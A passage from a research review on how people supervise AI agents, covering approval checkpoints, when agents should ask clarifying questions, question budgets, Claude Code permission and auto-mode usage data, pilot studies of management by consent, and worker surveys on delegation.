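The schedule could also adapt to an agent's record. Zhou and colleagues suggest starting with a success rate from benchmarks and updating it after each success or failure. For example, the software could count a 90% benchmark rate as nine successes and one failure. After 30 more successes, the estimate rises to 39 out of 40, or 97.5%, and the interval doubles by the approximation above. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also recommends that developers use an agent's demonstrated performance to decide when to relax approvals.

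If the software counts every error the user misses as a success, a careless user would make the agent look reliable and then get fewer checks. An occasional independent audit of finished work could correct the estimate of the agent's reliability without covering every action.

### Actions that nobody can redo

The model measures all harm as time, so it treats a wrong payment as a step to redo. At a success rate of 99%, it places only one check in a 16-step task, at the end, after the agent has paid. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends placing checks where the user can still change the outcome.

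Including money in the calculation changes the answer. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an agent is about to buy the wrong €500 ticket, and the user's time is worth €36 an hour. A ten-second check costs 10 cents and could prevent an expected loss of €5. Suppose the user catches only one wrong purchase in seven, which is about as often as Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command. The check still reduces the expected loss by about 70 cents, so it is worth making.

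Zhou and colleagues accept that time alone doesn't capture the cost of redoing a step, and suggest including money, emotional costs and risk. They also suggest studying mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. But a larger redoing cost would solve only part of the problem, because the model's checks cover completed steps. A check just before the payment can reveal that the agent chose the wrong flight, but not that it is about to enter the wrong card. To catch that mistake, the user has to see the proposed action before it runs, which an action guard makes possible.

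### Asking before the answer loses its value

The experiment's large saving for early errors fits the results of a study of missing information. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed a detail from task descriptions and gave it to the agent at a fixed point during the work. The agent couldn't ask for it, so the results reflect only the timing. The table shows the share of tasks that succeeded at least once in three attempts on a benchmark with online tools.

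| Missing detail | Never given | At 10% of the work | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Given at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
| The data to use | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |

Agents that learned the goal after 10% of the work did almost as well as those that knew it from the start, but by 30% three-quarters of the benefit was gone. Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about data keeps its value until about halfway through the work. That seems generous, since the advantage at 30% and 50% was only three percentage points and the groups were small. But in coding tasks, agents that learned a missing rule after 90% of the work still succeeded more often than those that never learned it (68% against 56%).

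The agents didn't ask questions at the right time on their own. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 of 100 sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 of 100, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models may do better, but the results suggest it is better to settle the goal before work starts, with a question or an editable plan, than to wait for the first checkpoint.

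The best moment to ask also depends on what other work the agent and the user have. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) analyse several agents that rely on the same person for answers. An agent that lacks a detail can search old records for it, ask the person, or continue with work that doesn't depend on it. An agent with other work left should sometimes ask sooner, because it can do that work while it waits for an answer, whereas searching takes up its own time. In one of their examples, the chance that the person has to answer a question rises from 50% to 75% when the agent has one extra unit of work, and this is still the optimal policy. So a designer shouldn't judge an agent only by how rarely it asks.

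The person also can't always rank each question without considering the other tasks. In another example, task A is urgent but its missing detail is probably in the records, while task B's detail probably isn't. If these are the only tasks, the person should answer A first. If a third task needs an answer that only the person has, it is better to answer B first while A's agent searches, since A may then not need the person. Wang and colleagues' method accounts for this, and cost 18% to 31% less on average than three standard rules in calculations with three or four tasks. It assumes that the software knows the probability of finding each answer and that the person's answers are always right.

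### Learning when to stop

An agent can stop for a check when certain conditions arise, rather than at fixed points. *Just A Rather Very Intelligent Spoken Agent* (2026) describes an assistant that pauses another agent when that agent's tools fail repeatedly, when it stops making progress, or when it is about to do something risky and irreversible. *Learn then Bet* (2026) describes software that learns such triggers from past runs as readable rules (stop if two particular things happen together, or if a third does), with mathematical limits on false alarms and missed errors. Of the works in the review *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), nine use learning to decide when or how to intervene, six rely on rules or thresholds, and the rest always intervene in the same way.

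Another approach is to predict when the user would want to step in. For *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 400 browser tasks that 20 people carried out with an agent. Some users rarely intervened, some took over late and finished the task themselves, and others stepped in briefly and handed control back. The researchers trained models on these records to predict interventions, then built an agent that asked the user only when the models predicted one.

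Sixteen people rated this agent 36.8% higher on average than earlier users had rated the previous version, which used the same underlying agent. Only four of them had used both versions, so differences between people could explain part of the gain. The predictions of when users would intervene were also still poor. The best model scored 0.303 on a timing scale from 0 to 1, barely above the 0.293 that Claude 4 Sonnet scored without special training. The best model's overall accuracy was 85.3%, the same as that of a rule that never predicts an intervention.

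Even perfect predictions of when people step in would not show when they should. A model trained on users who overlook errors would miss the same errors. People who never intervene give the model no examples to learn from, so Guo and colleagues had to leave them out of the training.

It may be more useful to predict which runs are likely to be wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test of two systems with almost equal accuracy. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed human review in 39.2% of cases and the other in 29.6%. A designer therefore can't tell how much checking an agent needs from its average success rate alone.

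A simpler method is to limit the number of questions. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) limited agents to one, two or three questions per customer-service task. They also calculated the burden on users' attention, which was higher for questions that were hard to read or not worth asking. Compared with unlimited questions, limits of one, two and three reduced this burden by 73%, 52% and 36%, respectively.

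Under the three question budgets, the agents kept 86% to 94% of their task score, but they could earn much of that score without asking anything. They kept 49%, 71% and 80% of the improvement that came from asking questions, with the lowest figure at one question per task.

Telling the agents to ask sparingly reduced the cost by only 16%. A version of Dong and colleagues' rule didn't reduce it at all, so a rule that is sound for a single question may still fail if the model misjudges the value of its questions. Reviewing each question against a record of the user's earlier answers cut the cost by another 13% with little loss.

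The models differed in how well they asked questions. On telephone-support tasks with no limit on questions, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 on average and gained 5.5 points, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. The best limit was two or three questions for the three models that asked most efficiently and one for the other five, so it may be worth letting an agent that asks more efficiently interrupt more often. These results come from simulated users, who don't get tired of answering. The limits applied only to optional questions, not to the confirmations that the task's rules required, so a designer could limit an agent's questions and still have a guard request confirmation before every payment.

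## What users say they want and what they choose

Users can usually switch off or click through a control they find tiresome, so designers need to know which controls users want and which they keep using. Interviews and surveys record what people say, and product data record what they do, but neither is a fully reliable measure of preference.

### An hour with Magentic-UI

Mozannar and colleagues had 12 people, all somewhat familiar with agents, use Magentic-UI for an hour. Participants ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes, and working out whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money.

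Seven participants edited plans, usually to add personal preferences. One said that, from a safety perspective, planning with the agent was a favourite part of the interface. People may like editing plans because it lets them say what they want, even if they are poor at finding the agent's mistakes.

Participants' views of action guards depended on the action. Four said the agent should ask about payments, one said sending emails and one said subscriptions. Six thought the agent didn't need approval to add an item to a shopping cart, which they saw as low risk. Two wanted more prompts than strictly necessary, so that the agent wouldn't make an important decision without them, and two thought the number of prompts was about right. These counts come from open interviews, so more participants may have agreed with a point than raised it.

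Three participants found it excessive to have to approve the revised plan after asking for a change. A summary of the differences, like Plover's, could shorten this second check. When a guard stopped the agent, four participants wanted the option to change the plan, not just answer yes or no.

They didn't object to every interruption, and five wanted the agent to ask more questions when a request was vague. One of the five had complained about both the cart prompts and the repeated approvals, but wanted a restaurant search to start with questions about budget and diet. Two people preferred to get several questions at once.

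The system scored 74.58 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, and 11 of the 12 participants did not find it unnecessarily complex. Yet only five wanted to use it frequently. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that people may need little help with web tasks, or that the format may not suit frequent use. The main complaint, raised by eight participants, was that the system was slow. The low figure therefore doesn't show what participants thought of the controls, especially since nobody tried a version without them.

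Five participants said they would want to run tasks in the background, and one said that constant watching "defeats the whole purpose". Three felt more comfortable leaving the agent alone because of the safeguards. One of these three noticed that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website but trusted it anyway. This is a single case, but it raises the possibility that visible safeguards make some users less careful.

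### Settings in Claude Code

Many Claude Code users let the agent skip prompts for far more than low-risk actions. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Five percent had allowed every shell command, and another 43% had written broad rules, such as one allowing any Python command. If the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users, fewer than 2% had written only narrow rules.

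In addition, 62% of users had at some point used "bypass permissions" or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. The 62% includes anyone who clicked "don't ask again" even once. The 25% is a share of sessions, so a few heavy users could account for much of it. For example, if a tenth of users ran half of all sessions and started half of those in bypass mode, they would account for the whole 25%.

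Magentic-UI's participants wanted prompts for some actions and not for others, whereas a rule that allows any Python program removes the prompt regardless of what the program does. But a user who wants to stop approving test runs may need a dozen narrow rules and will still get a prompt for the next unfamiliar command, while one broad rule takes a minute to write and stops these prompts. The settings could therefore come from people who would have preferred finer distinctions but didn't want to write all the rules.

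### How experienced users supervise

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users by experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work between one user message and the agent's next stop), compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

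Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each action and seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, people who turn off approval prompts may still want control, but in a different form.

Part of the rise could come from the shift to automatic approval, because a user who gets no prompts can only stop the agent by interrupting it. Suppose experience raises the share of automatic approval from 20% to 40% but doesn't change how often people interrupt within each mode. For the overall rate to rise from 5% to 9%, users would then have to interrupt about 1% of turns with manual approval and 21% with automatic approval. That gap is possible but seems unlikely, so experienced users probably also interrupt more often within the same mode.

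The experienced users may also be different people from the new ones. The figures cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have preferred to work without approval prompts from the start, and people who disliked the agent probably stopped using it early.

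Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than oversight. Anthropic had its model classify 500,000 interruptions, and the most common reason was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%). In 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had already received enough help. Among Anthropic's employees, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. How often people step in therefore depends on the agent and the task as well as on how much control they want.

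On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), which is the kind of question Magentic-UI's participants had asked for. Only 11% of stops were to get approval for an action.

Auto mode came out a month after this study. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that by August, Claude Code was working nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. The figure shows how much the new mode changed people's work, but not whether experienced users still step in more often than beginners.

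### Why settings are weak evidence of preference

Some people who kept Claude Code on manual approval when it was the default wanted the prompts, while others had never looked for an alternative. The same is now true of people who use auto mode. Anthropic acknowledges that its old default pushed new users towards approving actions manually, so part of the change in users' choices as they gain experience may be people finding the setting they had already wanted.

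Anthropic introduced the new default on some subscription plans before others, so it could estimate the default's effect by comparing new users on similar plans. If most of them kept whichever mode they started with, their settings would be weak evidence of what they want. Neither the announcement nor Vorwerck's article includes such a comparison.

People can also choose only from what a product offers. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users had two ways to avoid permission prompts before auto mode. They could use a sandbox, which was safe but needed configuring for each new capability, or they could skip all checks. Someone who skipped the checks did not want constant prompts, but may well have wanted the agent to ask before deleting a database.

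Convenience and productivity can also lead people who value control to give it up. Choosing "don't ask again" stops the prompts at once, while any harm is uncertain and comes later. Fewer prompts may also help users finish more work. Anthropic reports that users of auto mode on its business plans submit about 25% more code changes for review, although productive programmers may have adopted the mode first.

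Programmers are also unusual users, and software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls that Anthropic examined on its developer platform. Programmers can test code before anyone else uses it, so they risk less by letting the agent work alone. Anthropic warns that the shift away from approvals may be slower in fields where checking the agent's work takes as much skill as doing it. Programmers' choices are therefore weak evidence of what settings people would choose for an agent that handles their email and payments.

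Users' statements about what they want aren't necessarily more accurate than the settings they choose. Some of Yan's participants, for example, approved actions they had earlier said an assistant should never take. People probably want more control than their settings suggest, though they will probably exercise less of it than they say.

### How much control people need before they will use a system

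People often refuse to use an algorithm after learning that it makes mistakes, even if it is more accurate than they are. This tendency is known as algorithm aversion. Before language-model agents existed, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested the related question of whether people would accept an imperfect algorithm if they could change its output, in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*.

Participants estimated how 20 school students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. They earned a bonus for accuracy and could use their own estimates or a statistical model's. The researchers told them that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and told each group how much its members could change the model's estimates.

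| Permitted changes to the model's estimates | Chose the model, 288 people in a laboratory | Chose the model, 816 people online |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Any change to 10 of the 20 estimates | 73% | not tested |
| Up to 10 percentiles on each | 76% | 71% |
| Up to 5 percentiles on each | not tested | 71% |
| Up to 2 percentiles on each | not tested | 68% |

The laboratory study also had a group that saw the model's estimates and could use them freely, without choosing between the two methods.

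Being able to change the estimates made people much more willing to use the model, but how much they could change them made almost no difference. Those who could move each estimate by up to 2 percentiles moved it by only 1.33 on average. In a third study, participants were about as satisfied with limited changes as with unlimited ones.

The groups that could make changes were also more accurate because more of their members used the model, which forecast better than they did, not because their corrections helped. An editable plan might similarly make people more willing to use an agent, even if their edits don't improve its work.

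This suggests that users might accept an agent with only a few well-chosen controls. It also suggests that designers shouldn't judge a control by how many people it attracts, because a guard that misses most dangerous actions, or a plan editor whose changes the agent ignores, could attract nearly as many users as one that works.

The second conclusion is less secure because the studies compared different amounts of one kind of control, so they don't show that people would be equally happy with an editable plan and an action guard. The stakes were also low. A bad estimate reduced a bonus of at most $5, or 50 cents online, whereas an agent can empty an account. Except in the third study, participants chose before seeing how well the model worked. Involving users can also lower confidence, as He and colleagues found, possibly because it exposes them to the agent's mistakes.

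### Pilots who prefer to give consent

Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades and have seen it fail. For *Automation management strategies*, Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter surveyed 206 of them about three arrangements: management by consent, management by exception and full automation. In management by consent, the automation acts only after the pilot agrees, much as an agent does with a guard on every action. In management by exception, it can start an action by itself, and the pilot steps in if necessary.

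The pilots strongly preferred management by consent, most often because they wanted to stay in control. Their preference shifted towards management by exception when time was short, their workload was heavy or the task was less critical. Of the pilots, 78.2% said automation had surprised them at some point.

Olson and Sarter then tested how well consent protects pilots. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, 30 pilots flew eight simulated descents, each with a hidden conflict. Either the instructions from air traffic control contained incompatible goals, or the automation carried them out incorrectly. Pilots often missed the conflict and let the action go ahead, especially under time pressure. They did worst when the automation did more than they expected.

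*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) gives an example of this kind of surprise. When a pilot selects a different runway, some flight computers delete the altitude limits for the approach, because a new runway often means landing from the opposite direction. If the new runway is parallel to the old one, air traffic control still expects the pilot to keep to those limits. Pilots often don't notice the deletion because they check only what they expect to change. A user who asks an agent for a flight could miss that it also got them a credit card for the same reason.

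People who use agents may not prefer consent as strongly as the pilots did. Pilots are trained professionals who are legally responsible for the flight and are in the cockpit anyway, while people often use an agent so that they can do something else. The conditions that weakened the pilots' preference seem to apply more generally, since Magentic-UI's participants also cared least about prompts for low-risk actions. Consent also fails with agents, judging by how often Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command. Pilots wanted consent least when they were pressed for time, which is also when they missed the most conflicts, so giving it up then may have reduced their protection less than it seemed to.

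Agents have one advantage over the older cockpit systems, which is that they can ask the user questions. Olson points out that a flight computer couldn't ask the pilot whether a new runway also required new altitude limits, so its designers had to guess.

### How much involvement workers want

In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks they do on a computer. Workers rated how much human involvement they wanted in each task, on a five-level scale from none to continuous. The middle level, an equal partnership between worker and agent, was the most common answer in 47 occupations. For 47.5% of tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than AI experts considered necessary.

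The answers may not show how much collaboration workers wanted, because the survey question was how much "would be needed to complete this task effectively". A worker who would love to hand over a task but doubts that the agent can do it might choose a high level of involvement. In interviews, 28% of workers expressed worries or negative feelings about AI, and 45% of those workers mentioned a lack of trust in its accuracy or ability.

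Workers also said how much they would want an AI system to do a task if it could do it completely. The average answer was positive for 46.1% of tasks, so some of the demand for involvement may shrink as agents improve. But workers were less eager to hand over tasks they enjoyed or thought their job depended on, and better agents won't remove those reasons.

Workers could achieve an equal partnership through different types of control, such as editing the agent's plan, approving its actions or doing half of the steps themselves, as in Cocoa. Shao and colleagues collected their data between January and May 2025, when many workers had little idea of what agents could do. Their survey is good evidence that many people don't want full automation at work, but it provides little evidence about which interface they would like instead.

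### What the answers depend on

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) asked similar questions about private life as well as work. Each of 289 American adults who had used AI judged nine of 45 situations. They were more willing to hand over communication and travel than professional work or physical and mental health. Many favoured "bounded autonomy", in which the agent does much of the work but the person stays involved, supervises it or has the final say.

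Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students use the AI agent OpenClaw for five everyday tasks and rate each on a five-point scale. Students most wanted the agent to ask before acting when it drafted and sent an email to a professor (average 4.65), and they also trusted it least on that task (3.10). Checking which version of an assignment to submit had higher stakes, but students felt less need to be asked first and trusted the agent more.

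The researchers think people are most wary of actions that are both irreversible and visible to others. That is plausible, but only the email task had both features. In the assignment task, the agent only had to identify the right file and check for missing material, so the student could still catch a mistake before handing it in. The comparison therefore doesn't separate stakes from reversibility very well. The emails also went out from a test account with invented documents, so the students' reputations weren't at risk.

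Students were unhappy when the agent acted without showing them the action first, even if they rated the result as successful. Pochampally and colleagues call this delegation regret. A benchmark that measures only task completion would miss it, as would an end-of-task survey that asks only about the result.

Communication ranks high among the tasks people would delegate in one study, yet an email prompts the strongest wish for approval in the other. These findings are consistent if people want help with writing but want to decide what reaches another person. Some experienced programmers make the same distinction. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who uses auto mode for all coding but approves each comment on a colleague's work. A manager at Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. An engineer at the software company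 Gusto switches out of auto mode for changes to live systems and verifies every action by hand. These customers' exceptions are more informative than their praise, because Anthropic selected them for an article about the benefits of auto mode and they probably like it more than most users do.

An agent that asks only about irreversible actions might need very few prompts. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of agent actions on its developer platform were irreversible. A model made that estimate by looking at one action at a time, mostly without information about what happened afterwards. The share could be higher for an agent that shops or answers email.

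In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, people who had already used AI for a task wanted more automation of that task, and experienced Claude Code users used automatic approval more. But the programmers in Vorwerck's article used their knowledge to decide when to return to manual approval. Expertise may therefore change which actions people want to control more than how much control they want.

In a survey by Wheeler and colleagues, people who trusted an agent more also wanted to delegate more to it. The survey can't show which came first, since someone who wants to be rid of a chore may be more inclined to trust an agent that offers to do it. People who were more concerned that automation would make an activity less fulfilling wanted to delegate less. Privacy concerns had no separate association with the wish to delegate after the researchers adjusted for other factors. The students' trust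 varied with the task, so a dial that applies one setting to everything would suit them badly.

### Direct comparisons of the controls

Several experiments compare forms of control directly, but each covers only part of the range.

| Study | What it compared | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Editing the plan, checking actions, both or neither | Correct results, trust and mental load |
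| Yan | Approving every action, approving what a model hadn't already allowed, and setting rules first | How many unwanted actions people stopped |
| Zhou and colleagues | Planned checkpoints and confirm-at-end | Time and preference |

A fourth experiment, *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025), compared three settings of an autonomy dial. An agent wrote messages for the participant and either needed approval for every message, asked only when it detected a risk, or sent everything without asking. The researchers chose the setting, so the experiment measured how people react to each one, not which they would pick. At the highest setting, participants could watch but not step in. Most real agents have a stop button, so a bad reaction to that setting could be a reaction to the lack of one rather than to the agent's autonomy.

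In *Towards Informed Autonomy Design* (2026), a study of agents in cars, people most often chose to do the task without any help from the system (575 selections). Letting the system do it with their approval came second (534). Approval can therefore look like the most popular choice if people can't decline the agent. Surveys that offer only different kinds of agent will miss people who want none, as will studies of an agent's existing users.

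Of the studies in the table, only the one by Zhou and colleagues measured which arrangement people preferred, and 81% chose checkpoints over a single check at the end. No experiment appears to have had the same people use an editable plan, an action guard and an autonomy dial, and then say which they would keep. Asking them to pick one might be a mistake, because someone who values two of these controls has no reason to give up either. Magentic-UI's participants, for example, used plans to express their preferences and wanted guards for payments.
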